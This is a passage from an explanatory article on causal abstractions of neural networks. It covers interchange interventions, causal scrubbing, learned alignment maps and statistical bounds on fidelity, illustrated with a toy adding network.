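# Causal abstractions of neural networks and what simplified ones can guarantee on unfamiliar inputs

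## What is a causal abstraction of a neural network, and why want a compact one?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers in those steps, and a large network has billions of them, so you learn almost nothing about why the network answers as it does by reading them one by one. A causal abstraction is a much smaller model of the same computation. It has a few variables that people can name, and changing one of them has effects that match those of the corresponding change inside the network. The idea comes from the study of causality. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms trained networks run, use it to define exactly what it means for a network to implement a given algorithm.

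The Stanford AI Lab wrote in a blog post that the method should help determine whether a network is robust to specific kinds of input, treats all groups fairly, and is safe to deploy. Answering any of these questions requires knowing something about inputs that nobody has tried yet. But people can only check a small model on the inputs they have, and one that matches the network well on those may not match it on others.

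### Reading a network as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables and a set of rules, one per variable, that compute each variable's value from the values of other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it as a pair $(\mathbf{V}, \mathcal{F})$ of variables $\mathbf{V}$ and rules $\mathcal{F}$. If the dependencies contain no loops, you can run the model by starting from the variables that depend on nothing and working forward.

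Neural networks fit this description. The variables are the activations, the numbers that the network's units hold while it processes an input, and the weights give the rule for computing each one. We treat the network as the low-level model.

To intervene on a variable is to replace its rule with a constant. Its usual causes no longer affect it, and everything downstream recomputes from the new value. Feeding the network an input is also an intervention, on the input variables. An experimenter can intervene on any activation in a network, as often as they like and with perfect precision. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure or set the small-scale variables at will. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that in most sciences the detailed causal model only approximates a truth nobody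 can see, whereas researchers have a network's detailed model in full but lack a smaller one.

The high-level model is a second causal model with fewer and more meaningful variables. An alignment map connects it to the network. For each high-level variable, the map specifies which group of activations represents it and which high-level value each pattern of those activations encodes. The description omits activations that belong to no group.

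### A network that adds three numbers

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain their method with a network that takes three whole numbers X, Y and Z, each from 0 to 9, and outputs their sum. Suppose it always gets the sum right. A natural hypothesis is that it first computes S = X + Y and then S + Z, as a person might. The high-level model has five variables (X, Y, Z, S and the output), and the alignment map pairs S with the activations at some location L in the middle of the network.

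Checking the network's outputs can't test this hypothesis, because a network that first adds Y and Z, and then X, gives the same output on every input. The two differ only in what happens when someone changes a value partway through the computation.

To test the hypothesis, the experimenter performs an interchange intervention. They run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at L. Then they run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at L with the recorded ones and let the computation continue. The matching operation in the high-level model sets S to 4 + 5 = 9 and leaves Z at 3, so the model outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test.

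An output of 6, the sum of the base input, would instead suggest that the network uses nothing stored at L. An output of 15, the sum of the source input, would suggest that L holds the full total, including Z. An output of 9 would be consistent with L holding just one of the three numbers.

This particular pair of inputs has a weakness, though. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is exactly 3 larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so a location that held Y + Z would also produce 12 (1 + 5 + 6), and so would one that held X + Z. A less regular source such as (5, 9, 4) tells all the cases apart:

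| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (5, 9, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| X only | 9 | 10 |
| Y only | 9 | 13 |
| Z only | 9 | 7 |
| X + Y | 12 | 17 |
| X + Z | 12 | 11 |
| Y + Z | 12 | 14 |
| X + Y + Z | 15 | 18 |

The table is based on the assumption that the network gets any information missing from L by another route. An output that isn't in the table, such as 13.7, would mean that the network does something the hypothesis doesn't account for, or that activations from one run aren't meaningful when inserted into another.

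A single output of 12 is therefore weak evidence. Geiger and colleagues require the network and the high-level model to agree for every combination of base and source. A thousand possible inputs give a million combinations, which a computer can test for a network this small. If the two agree on all of them, and a second location passes the same kind of test for Z, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network.

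This is a stronger result than probing gives. In probing, a researcher trains a small separate model to read some quantity, such as X + Y, off the activations. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it. Interchange interventions show whether it does. For example, a probe might read Z off the activations at L because they correlate with Z, while an interchange intervention would show that Z has no influence on the output through L.

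### The consistency condition

The general requirement behind the example is that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the high-level model. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the high-level model and $i$ is an intervention on the network. $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network under that intervention, and Run gives the resulting value of every variable. The function $\tau$ turns a full set of activations into values of the high-level variables, and $\omega$ turns an intervention on activations into an intervention on high-level variables. The alignment map determines both functions. The equation must hold for every intervention that $\omega$ covers.

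In the adding network, let $i$ be "input (1, 2, 3), with L overwritten by its value on (4, 5, 6)". On the left-hand side, running the network and applying $\tau$ gives X = 1, Y = 2, Z = 3, S = 9 and output 12. On the right-hand side, $\omega$ turns the intervention into "X = 1, Y = 2, Z = 3, S = 9", and running the high-level model also gives 12. No ordinary input puts the network in a state where S is 9 but X + Y is 3, so the test can detect structure that input–output checks miss.

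An alignment map can discard detail by ignoring some variables, by merging several variables into one (as when all the activations at L become S), or by merging values, so that different activation patterns count as the same value. Geiger and colleagues prove that any such map breaks down into these operations. The risk of discarding detail is easiest to see with merged values. The pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6) both give S = 9, but they may produce slightly different activations at L. The merge is harmless if the rest of the network responds to both in the same way. Otherwise, "S = 9" has no single effect, so S is not a proper causal variable of that network.

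Researchers have checked the condition in full only for tiny networks. Geiger and colleagues built one by hand for a task they call hierarchical equality, in which the network sees two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are both matched or both mismatched. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base input with one source input, and 531,441 combinations with two sources, and they confirmed with code that the equation holds in every case. When a network learns the same task by training, the algorithm isn't visible in its weights. It can still be found, but only after rotating the activations into new coordinates, because trained networks tend to spread one variable over many neurons.

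This is a reason to allow flexible alignment maps, but their complexity has to be limited. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a map of unrestricted complexity can always produce a perfect alignment, so finding one would not show that the network implements the abstraction. For networks of realistic size, researchers sample interventions and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of those interventions on which the network's output agrees with the abstraction's.

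### Where the definition comes from

The formal condition predates its use on neural networks. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) studied when two causal models at different levels of detail describe the same system. For example, physicists can reason about the temperature and pressure of a litre of gas without tracking its roughly $10^{22}$ molecules. Rubenstein and colleagues called the relation between models that justifies this an exact transformation.

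Their example of a failed abstraction is total cholesterol. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but trials that changed it through diet gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount while one helps the patient and the other harms them, so no consistent high-level model can use total cholesterol as its causal variable. S would fail in the same way in the adding network if (4, 5) and (3, 6) produced internal states with different effects.

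Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that exact transformation is too permissive. The original definition covered models with probabilities, and a convenient choice of probabilities could hide real differences between two models. It also allowed a free choice of how interventions correspond, which could hide further differences. They proposed a series of stricter definitions in which the translation of states determines the translation of interventions. The strictest, constructive abstraction, also requires each high-level variable to have its own separate group of low-level variables. Work on neural networks mostly starts from constructive abstraction.

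In one of their examples, 99 voters fall into three groups, and two advertisements may sway them. A model that tracks only each group's vote total works well if the only interventions are running or pulling an advertisement. If someone can also fix a single person's vote, it's no longer clear what the corresponding change at group level would be. Whether the group-level model is consistent with the voter-level one can therefore depend on which interventions are permitted. For a neural network, the permitted interventions usually come from inputs, since an interchange intervention copies activations that some actual input produced. An abstraction that holds for the interventions from one set of inputs hasn't been tested on those that another set would add.

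Exact agreement is hard to achieve in messy systems, so *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, defined a version that allows error. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues then applied the framework to trained language models. The models had to judge the logical relation between two sentences containing quantifiers and negations. One based on BERT, an early Transformer language model, reached 88% accuracy on a hard test split, while an older kind of network reached 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT model partially implemented the tree-shaped logical algorithm behind the dataset, but revealed no such structure in the weaker network. Even in this favourable case, where the dataset came from a known algorithm, the BERT model did not meet the condition for exact agreement.

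The general theory that Geiger and colleagues posted in January 2023 (journal version May 2025) extends the definitions to variables that overlap across neurons, adds a graded notion of fidelity, and recasts many other interpretability methods as special cases. Almost all of this work starts with a human guess at the high-level model. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries instead to recover the high-level model directly from the low-level system, assuming that many low-level variables play similar roles.

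### Why compactness matters

A network's weights are a complete description of it, and in that sense, as Geiger and colleagues remark, we already have every low-level causal fact about the system. The network also satisfies the consistency condition with itself, with every activation standing for itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a circuit, the subset of a network's components that carries out one behaviour, is likewise a valid interpretation of itself, but not a useful one.

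A faithful description of a network trained on a hard task is likely to be large and complicated in any notation, so translating the network into, say, a decision tree would leave a reader no better off. A description that people can understand has to leave out some of the detail. People learn how an operating system works by finding out what the main modules are and how they interact, and they look inside a module only when they need to, rather than reading all the source code in order.

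A causal abstraction can leave out detail about a network's mechanism or about its behaviour, with different consequences. The high-level adder leaves out how the network gets from X and Y to their sum, but loses no information about the output. An even smaller model of the adding network also leaves out detail about behaviour, because S, Z and the output can each only be "odd" or "even". It passes the consistency test: S is odd (9) and Z is odd (3), so the output should be even, and 12 is even. This model is more compact than the adder and just as exact, but it can't distinguish 12 from 14. Merging values further eventually produces a model with one value per variable, which is never wrong but contains no information about the network's behaviour.

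Which details are irrelevant therefore depends on the question. Beckers and Halpern acknowledge that what counts as an inessential difference is partly in the eye of the beholder. Someone who only needs to know whether totals are even, for example, should prefer the odd–even model.

A compact model also helps automated checkers, which, like people, are limited in how much they can work through. Software engineers have long used a technique called abstract interpretation, in which a tool verifies a program by tracking coarse facts about its variables, such as their signs, instead of their exact values. Geiger and colleagues show that abstract interpretation is a special case of constructive abstraction.

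Causal abstraction is based on the assumption that copying a network's intermediate steps is the most practical way to get an approximation that stays accurate on a broad range of inputs. This is plausible but could turn out to be wrong. The intermediate steps would hardly matter if we had a short program and a proof that its outputs stay close to the network's on every input, but nobody has such a proof. Without one, there is no particular reason to expect a small program fitted to the network's answers on a narrow set of inputs to keep matching them outside that set.

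### Guaranteeing, predicting and searching

How accurate a compact model has to be depends on what people want it for, and the discussion tends to conflate purposes that require very different degrees of fidelity. For example, suppose a flawed version of the adding network adds correctly except when X and Y are both 9, where L encodes 17 instead of 18 and the output is one too low. This happens on 10 of the 1,000 possible inputs. The simple adder (S = X + Y, then S + Z) still gives the network's exact output on the other 990, so by most standards it is an excellent description. But it is also an incomplete abstraction, meaning that it leaves out computation that affects the output. In this case, the omitted computation, or remainder, accounts for all of the network's mistakes.

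A guarantee is a statement that holds for every input in a stated set, or a proven bound on how often it fails. The claim that this network always adds digits correctly is false, even with a 99% fit, but running it on all thousand digit triples proves that it errs on at most 1% of them. That proof covers only those thousand inputs, weighted equally. Exhaustive checking is infeasible for language models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments) allows around $10^{94}$ possible prompts just 20 tokens long. Any guarantee would have to come from reasoning about the network's structure. A compact model would help with that, provided that somebody can bound the effect of what it leaves out.

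Guarantees may also no longer hold when the inputs change. Inputs are out of distribution when they come from a different source than the inputs used to train the network or test the abstraction. Two-digit numbers would be out of distribution for the adder. So would familiar digits from a user who mostly adds nines, and the 1% figure would be very inaccurate for that user.

Predicting failures doesn't require proof. An occasional wrong forecast is tolerable if the high-level model usually flags failures before they happen. But it must be accurate on the failures in particular, and average fidelity is weak evidence of that. The simple adder matches the flawed network 99% of the time but predicts none of its errors, because it always adds correctly. To predict them, it would need an extra clause for the double nine, and a model of a real network may need a great many such clauses. *Bucketing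 the Good Apples* (Puyin, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of uneven fidelity. It presents a method for finding the region of inputs on which a proposed interpretation is highly faithful, and then identifying what sets the remaining inputs apart, which can reveal a distinction that the high-level model lacks.

An abstraction can be even less accurate and still help in a search for failures. An adversarial example is an input chosen to make the network give a wrong or unwanted output, and (9, 9, 4) is one for the flawed adder. In the high-level model, S depends only on X and Y, so a tester can hold Z fixed and look for pairs where the activations at L stop tracking the sum, checking 100 cases instead of 1,000. The model doesn't have to contain the flaw or be accurate near it, because the tester runs every suspicious input through the real network. Any failure confirmed this way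 is real, however poor the abstraction. If the model is misleading, the tester loses some time and may miss errors that arise elsewhere, so finding no failures doesn't show that the network has none.

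## How is a proposed abstraction tested, and what can the tests miss?

Researchers who sample interventions on a large network usually also check only part of the consistency condition. In an Alignment Forum post, Erik and co-authors compared three tests that leave out different parts of it: interchange interventions scored by IIA, causal scrubbing, and Erik's own proposal, locally consistent abstractions. An exact causal abstraction always scores 100% on IIA and is always locally consistent. Otherwise, each test probably accepts some explanations that another would reject, though the post doesn't give a counterexample for every pair.

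The adding network can illustrate all three. It takes digits X, Y and Z, and the hypothesis is that it computes S = X + Y at a location L and then adds Z.

### Interchange interventions

The experimenter copies activations from the network's run on a source input into its run on a base input, as in the earlier example, and makes the matching change in the high-level model. They can change several high-level variables at once, each with its own source input. They then finish both runs and compare only the final outputs.

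Write $N(b; s_1, \dots, s_k)$ for the network's output on base input $b$ after replacements from $k$ source inputs, and $H(b; s_1, \dots, s_k)$ for the output of the high-level model. Over a set of inputs $D$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|^{k+1}} \sum_{b, s_1, \dots, s_k \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[N(b; s_1, \dots, s_k) = H(b; s_1, \dots, s_k)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

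The procedure is convenient because you don't have to specify how the activations encode a value. To test whether L holds X + Y, you copy whatever is at L. But without a rule for decoding the activations, you can't compare intermediate values. After an intervention, you can't tell whether the list of numbers at L matches S = 9 in the high-level model. So an IIA of 100% doesn't establish the full consistency condition when the high-level model has several intermediate variables.

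The test's reliability also depends on how many variables the experimenter replaces at once. Early versions replaced one at a time. Suppose a network computes the same yes-or-no answer five times and outputs the majority. Replacing a single copy never changes the output, so someone can attribute a different task to each copy and, with some care, get a perfect score for a false explanation. Erik and co-authors constructed such a case, and current versions of the test detect the error by replacing several variables together.

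### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tests interpretability hypotheses with causal scrubbing. The experimenter makes only replacements that should change nothing according to the high-level model, then checks whether the network's output stays the same.

In the adding network, the base input (1, 2, 3) has S = 3 and an output of 6. The input (3, 0, 7) also has S = 3, so if the hypothesis is right, its activations at L can replace the base input's without changing the output. The experimenter makes this replacement and also uses activations from an unrelated random input for everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, including any route from X and Y to the output that bypasses L. The output should still be 6. If L held only X, the network would have to get Y by another route, which would now carry a random digit, so the output would usually be wrong.

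Causal scrubbing uses the high-level model only to choose the replacements, so the model's output doesn't have to be the same kind as the network's. Researchers usually use the method to test explanations of a network's loss (a number that measures how wrong its predictions are) rather than its full output. They also average the original and scrubbed outputs over many inputs before comparing them, which makes the test more lenient because an output that is too high on one input can cancel one that is too low on another.

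Causal scrubbing is stricter in a different respect, because it first makes a separate copy of the computation for every path from input to output, which Erik and co-authors call treeification. Suppose A feeds B and C, B feeds C and D, and C feeds D, which is the output. D depends directly only on B and C, so without the copies, replacing activations can mix at most two inputs in D. There are three paths (A–B–D, A–B–C–D and A–C–D), so with the copies the experimenter can mix three. Some of the resulting activations could never arise from interventions on the original network, and an explanation may fail on them. The copying can make the running time grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. A commenter on the post thought the main benefit was that separate paths let a researcher state more precise hypotheses, such as that one component matters only through its effect on one particular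 later component.

### Locally consistent abstractions

This test needs an explicit rule for decoding the activations that stand for each high-level variable. Researchers would normally learn these rules from data. They then check the explanation one step at a time. For each high-level variable $v$, the condition is

$$\tau_v\big(f_v(\mathbf{a})\big) = g_v\big(\tau(\mathbf{a})\big)$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the set of activations that feed into $v$, $f_v$ is the network's rule for computing the next activations from them, $g_v$ is the high-level rule for the same step, and $\tau$ decodes activations into high-level values. You can run the network for one step and decode the result, or decode first and run the high-level model for one step, and the answers should be the same.

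At L, decoding the activations for X = 4 and Y = 5 should give 9. At the output, the decoded S plus the decoded Z should equal the number the network produces. The second check starts from the network's own activations at L, so an error in the first check doesn't affect it. IIA and causal scrubbing, by contrast, let the effects of an intervention run all the way to the output.

### Explanations on which the tests disagree

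The comparison gives several explanations for which the result depends on the test:

| Explanation | IIA | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains circuits that the network lacks and that don't affect the output | passes | passes | fails |
| Copies its inputs forward at every step | fails | passes | fails |
| Mentions only one of two duplicate circuits | fails | fails | often passes |
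| Runs the network's pendulum simulation at lower precision | large error | large error | small error |

The invented circuits pass because IIA and causal scrubbing check only the output. In the extreme case of a network that always outputs the same constant, an explanation can include any steps before that constant and still pass. For the adding network, someone could add a variable for whether X is prime and align it with activations that nothing later uses, without lowering IIA. This explanation would fail the local test if those activations carry no information about whether X is prime. Preferring compact explanations would also rule out some invented circuits, but Erik and co-authors don't know whether it would rule out all of them.

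The copying explanation has one high-level node for every node in the network, and each stores everything it receives. For the input (1, 2, 3), it ends with the list (1, 2, 3) and never computes 6. It gets a perfect score on causal scrubbing without describing the computation, because it treats all information as relevant and so leaves the experimenter nothing to replace. The commenter argued that this isn't a fundamental feature of causal scrubbing and that the method could be extended to interventions that change the high-level values.

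Duplicate circuits cause the opposite problem. If a network computes an answer twice and averages the results, replacing one copy moves the output only halfway, so an explanation that mentions just that copy fails on IIA, even though each of its steps is correct and it predicts every ordinary output. The local test can also miss a mechanism that was inactive during testing. If an activation has the same value on every test input but a different one elsewhere, an explanation that treats it as a constant can still pass the local test. The other tests sometimes expose the error, because combining activations from different inputs can push a later activation away from its usual value.

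The pendulum in the last row is a double pendulum, one hanging from another. Its motion is chaotic, so tiny differences in its state soon become large ones. A network simulates it with 64-bit numbers, and the explanation is the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. Every step is right except for a small rounding error, and the local test adds these errors up. Under the global tests, each error affects all the later steps, and after a long enough run the two outputs bear no resemblance to each other. The explanation is a nearly perfect account of how the network works, but it is useless for predicting where the pendulum ends up.

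Erik expects the tests to agree much of the time in practice, and thinks it is poorly understood how much reliability on new inputs improves with stricter tests.

### Learning the alignment map

Each test needs an alignment map, and researchers used to look for one by trying groups of neurons one after another. This is slow, and it fails if the network spreads a variable over neurons that also carry other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the map by gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that also trains the networks.

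Their smallest example is a network that computes the logical AND of two bits. It has two hidden neurons, $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. One hypothesis is that $h_1$ stores the first bit and $h_2$ the second. To test it, we run the network on the base input (0, 1) but replace $h_1$ with its value from the source input (1, 1). In the high-level model, this changes the first bit to 1, so the output is "true". But in the network, $h_1 + h_2 = 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the output is "false".

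The hypothesis fails only because the network's weights have rotated the two bits by 20 degrees. If you rotate the hidden values back, their coordinates are exactly the first and second bits. If you then swap the first coordinate and reapply the rotation, the network gets 1.88 and answers "true", as predicted.

The general form of this intervention is

$$h' = R^{-1}\Big(P_0 R\, h_b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_j R\, h_{s_j}\Big)$$

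where $h_b$ is the network's activations on the base input and $h_{s_j}$ those on the $j$-th source input. $R$ rotates activations into new coordinates. $P_j$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the $j$-th high-level variable and sets the rest to zero, while $P_0$ keeps the coordinates assigned to no variable. $R^{-1}$ rotates the combined result back, and the network continues from $h'$.

DAS looks for the rotation that makes the network behave most like the high-level model under these interventions:

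$$\min_R \sum_{b, s_1, \dots, s_k} \mathrm{Loss}\big(N_R(b; s_1, \dots, s_k),\; H(b; s_1, \dots, s_k)\big)$$

Here $N_R$ is the network's output after an intervention that uses $R$, and the loss increases as the two outputs differ more. The search changes only $R$, so the researcher still has to choose the high-level model, the layer, and the number of coordinates for each variable.

On the hierarchical equality task, Geiger and colleagues used a learned rotation and found an IIA of 100% in the first layer of a trained network for the high-level model that computes both equalities and then compares them. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. A rival model, in which the network only stores the first object, scored about 50%, as expected by chance. These figures are the best of three runs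 and were measured on the data used to fit the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high.

Their second experiment gives a reason for caution even about a perfect score. It used the language model BERT, fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a 100% match for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second. But a second rotation could split that variable almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word (IIA 97–98%). The network was storing the pair of words at that point, without separately representing how they relate. In the equality network, the same check failed to split the variable, which is much better evidence that the network had computed the relation.

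### The objection from flexible maps

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be as simple as a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens when the map can be any reversible function. Its proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that suitable activations can produce any output. Roughly, a flexible enough map can then recover the whole input from the activations, compute whatever variable the hypothesis needs, and translate the result of a swap into activations that yield the predicted output. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. With such a map, "X + Y first" and "Y + Z first" could both fit the same adding network perfectly, although interchange interventions were supposed to tell them apart.

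The experiments show that this can happen in practice. With non-linear maps, IIA exceeded 80% on hierarchical equality in untrained networks with random weights. The first layer's advantage, one of the main patterns in the DAS results, disappeared. Further experiments used Pythia language models and a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, a model reads that Anna and Tom went out and that Tom gave a book to someone, and has to complete the sentence with "Anna". The maps reached 100% IIA on models with random weights. They also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

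Replies to the objection restrict the map without disputing the proof. The simplest is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, and the paper itself says the problem doesn't arise in that case. But a linear map will miss anything the network encodes non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks encode some concepts that way. A linear map can also still fit noise. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks, it achieved nothing on small ones, but IIA rose above chance once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input.

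Another reply is to treat the complexity of the map as part of the result. As the Pythia models trained, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. So if a match needs only a simple map in the trained network but a complicated one in an untrained copy, that is evidence that training created the structure.

Even so, there is still no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, which is the dilemma of the paper's title.

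In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) suggest adding three requirements to the test. Each high-level variable must have its own separate group of low-level variables, and the experimenter must both intervene on several variables at once and disturb the parts that the explanation leaves out. The group says these requirements reduce the problem without eliminating it. Pimentel also co-wrote the paper that raised the objection.

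### Checking the tests on systems with known structure

Tests are hard to judge on trained networks because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. Méloux and colleagues therefore assembled ten simulated systems with agreed high-level descriptions, including a gas of particles, a population of predators and prey, logic circuits, the MOS 6502 processor, and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they wrote a correct explanation and deliberately broken ones, then computed more than thirty metrics. They required a metric to give an error of at most 0.10 to a correct explanation and at least 0.15 to a broken one. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best, while those that compare outputs or check what information the system's states contain were unreliable.

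The group's own metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), averages the mismatch between the two models over sampled interventions:

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{\nu, \mu}\big[\, d\big(H_\nu,\; \tau(N_\mu)\big)\big]$$

Here $\nu$ is an intervention on the high-level model and $\mu$ a matching one on the low-level system, $H_\nu$ and $N_\mu$ are the resulting outputs, $\tau$ translates low-level values into high-level ones, and $d$ measures the difference. Unlike IIA, CAE uses an explicit translation of values, so the experimenter can set a variable to any value in its range. Some interventions also add noise to variables the explanation omits, which shouldn't change the output if those variables are irrelevant.

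The group then built six small cases in which a right and a wrong explanation agree under ordinary observation. Over 100 runs of each, CAE distinguished the two in all six cases, and IIA in only two. Without the added noise, CAE missed two cases. In one of these, the explanation is that X determines M and M determines Y, but the system also has a backup path to Y that becomes active only when two omitted variables differ. They never differ in normal operation, so a test that doesn't change them can't detect the path.

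Another case that IIA missed is more debatable. The system computes $m = 2x$ and then $z = m + 3$. The wrong explanation has $m = 3x$ and $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$, which gives the same $z$. The two models also agree on $z$ when $m$ is copied from one run to another. CAE finds the difference by setting $m$ directly. With $m = 6$, the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7. But the explanation would be correct if its $m$ were the same quantity as the system's $m$, expressed in units that make the number 1.5 times as large. IIA leaves the units open, so whether this is a failure depends on whether the explanation includes a claim about them.

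Two of the other results are hard to reconcile with the usual definition of IIA. In one case, the explanations differ only at a value of $m$ that no input produces. Interchange interventions copy values from actual inputs, so they should miss this difference, yet the group reports that IIA detected it. In the other case, $m$ affects $y$, but the wrong explanation says it doesn't. Copying $m$ between runs should reveal the error, but the group reports that IIA missed it. Noise in the simulations or a non-standard implementation might explain both results. Reversing both would leave the total at two out of six.

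About 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations. The number needed depends mainly on how rare the error is. If an explanation is wrong on a fraction $p$ of cases, detecting the error takes a number of tests proportional to $1/p$, however large the network is. The flawed adding network goes wrong when X and Y are both 9, so you would need about 300 random source inputs for a 95% chance of drawing at least one such case. Detecting an error on one input in a million with the same probability would take about three million.

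These results hold for interventions the group sampled from distributions it chose, mostly uniform over the possible values, and for maps it wrote by hand. None of the ten systems is a trained neural network. Only two, the logic circuit and a gene network, have omitted variables to disturb, so most of the evidence for that part of the test comes from the small cases.

### Putting bounds on measured fidelity

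Researchers usually report IIA as a single number, even though it comes from a finite sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, supplies the missing error bars. The evaluator first states a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and a distribution of interventions $\Pi$. Fidelity $F$ is then the probability that the two models agree on a random draw from both. If $\hat{F}$ is the measured share of agreements in $n$ independent draws, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

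$$|\hat{F} - F| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 5,000 draws and 95% confidence, the error is at most about 0.019. This bound holds only if the evaluator fixes $n$ in advance. People often watch the results come in and stop when they look good, so Asiaee also gives bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously. The simplest of these is wider, at 0.046 for 5,000 draws. A second version, which is tighter when the scores vary little, cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in the experiments.

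Asiaee tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, using reduced versions of the network as the high-level models. Each kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. An intervention swapped each retained unit's activation, with some fixed probability, for its value on another image. The measured fidelity depended heavily on that probability:

| Method of reduction | Fidelity, swap probability 0.1 | Fidelity, swap probability 0.5 |
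|---|---|---|
| Remove the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units with learned linear formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Remove units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

At a swap probability of 0.1, 64 samples were enough to certify that the first reduction has a fidelity of at least 0.90. At 0.5, no reduction came close to that threshold. The reduced networks and the images were the same at both swap probabilities, so a certified fidelity means little without the intervention distribution. The score also depends on how disagreement is measured. At a swap probability of 0.5, Asiaee scored one abstraction at 0.674 by counting mismatched answers and at 0.578 by comparing the full output probabilities.

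A second experiment tested GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, on the IOI task. Researchers ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored a circuit's activations from the clean prompt, and measured how much of the correct behaviour returned. A circuit of 13 attention heads (the components that move information between words) recovered 97.2% on average, and 357 samples were enough to certify a recovery of at least 95%. A circuit of 3 heads recovered 96.4%, and certifying the same bound took 840 samples. These results support a claim about how those heads affect the model's behaviour on prompts of this kind, which is weaker than showing that a high-level algorithm matches the model.

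The bounds also assume that the evaluator chose the explanation before drawing the samples. Someone who tests 20 circuits and reports the best one has to account for the other 19, for example by dividing the allowed error probability for each bound by 20. For the same reason, a bound on a learned alignment map requires interventions that were not used to fit it.

Asiaee states that the method deals with estimation and can't determine whether an abstraction captures the right causal structure. An overly flexible map that scores perfectly would also receive a tight bound. A certified fidelity of 0.95 still allows the models to disagree on one draw in twenty, possibly always on the same kind of input.

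## How much fidelity does a compact abstraction give up?

High fidelity doesn't make an abstraction good, because two useless models always have it: the network itself, and a model with a single state that never changes. *Research agenda*, an online post that sketches a theory of abstraction for computations of any kind, explains why both pass. The post treats a computation as a set of memory states and a function $f$ that takes each state to the next. A function $A$ translates these detailed states into simpler ones. The consistency condition then requires a simpler step function $f'$ for which

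$$A(f(m)) = f'(A(m))$$

in every state $m$. If $A$ leaves all states unchanged, $f'$ can be $f$ itself, and the two sides are trivially equal. If $A$ sends all states to a single one, both sides equal that state whatever the network does.

To rule these models out, the post also requires that the abstraction be as small as possible on some measure and help predict the aspects of the output that somebody cares about. Both requirements are needed because smallness alone would select the model with one state, while predictive value alone would select the full network. The author admits that these goals are vague and that this vagueness is much of the difficulty. It isn't clear how to measure size, and different measures favour different abstractions.

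### Measuring size

The easiest way to measure compactness is to count variables, but a variable can hold almost anything. The high-level adder has one intermediate variable, S = X + Y, which has 19 possible values. A model that stores the pair (X, Y) and looks up the total in a table also has one intermediate variable, but the pair has 100 possible values. Counting values as well as variables distinguishes the two models, but it doesn't measure how complicated their rules are.

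You can also call one abstraction smaller than another if you can compute all its values from the other's. The odd–even model is smaller than the adder in this sense, because you can work out from S whether S is odd. This ordering needs no arbitrary units, but it leaves many pairs unranked. For example, it doesn't rank "X + Y first" against "Y + Z first", because you can't compute Y + Z from X + Y and Z.

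Researchers who study circuits often count components, but the count partly reflects the size of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes, in discussing earlier work on indirect object identification, that circuits in larger models can need more components even when the algorithm stays the same. The paper also introduces interpretive compression, a measure of how abstract an interpretation is.

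Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, measure size by description length, the number of bits it takes to write an explanation down. They start from a sum:

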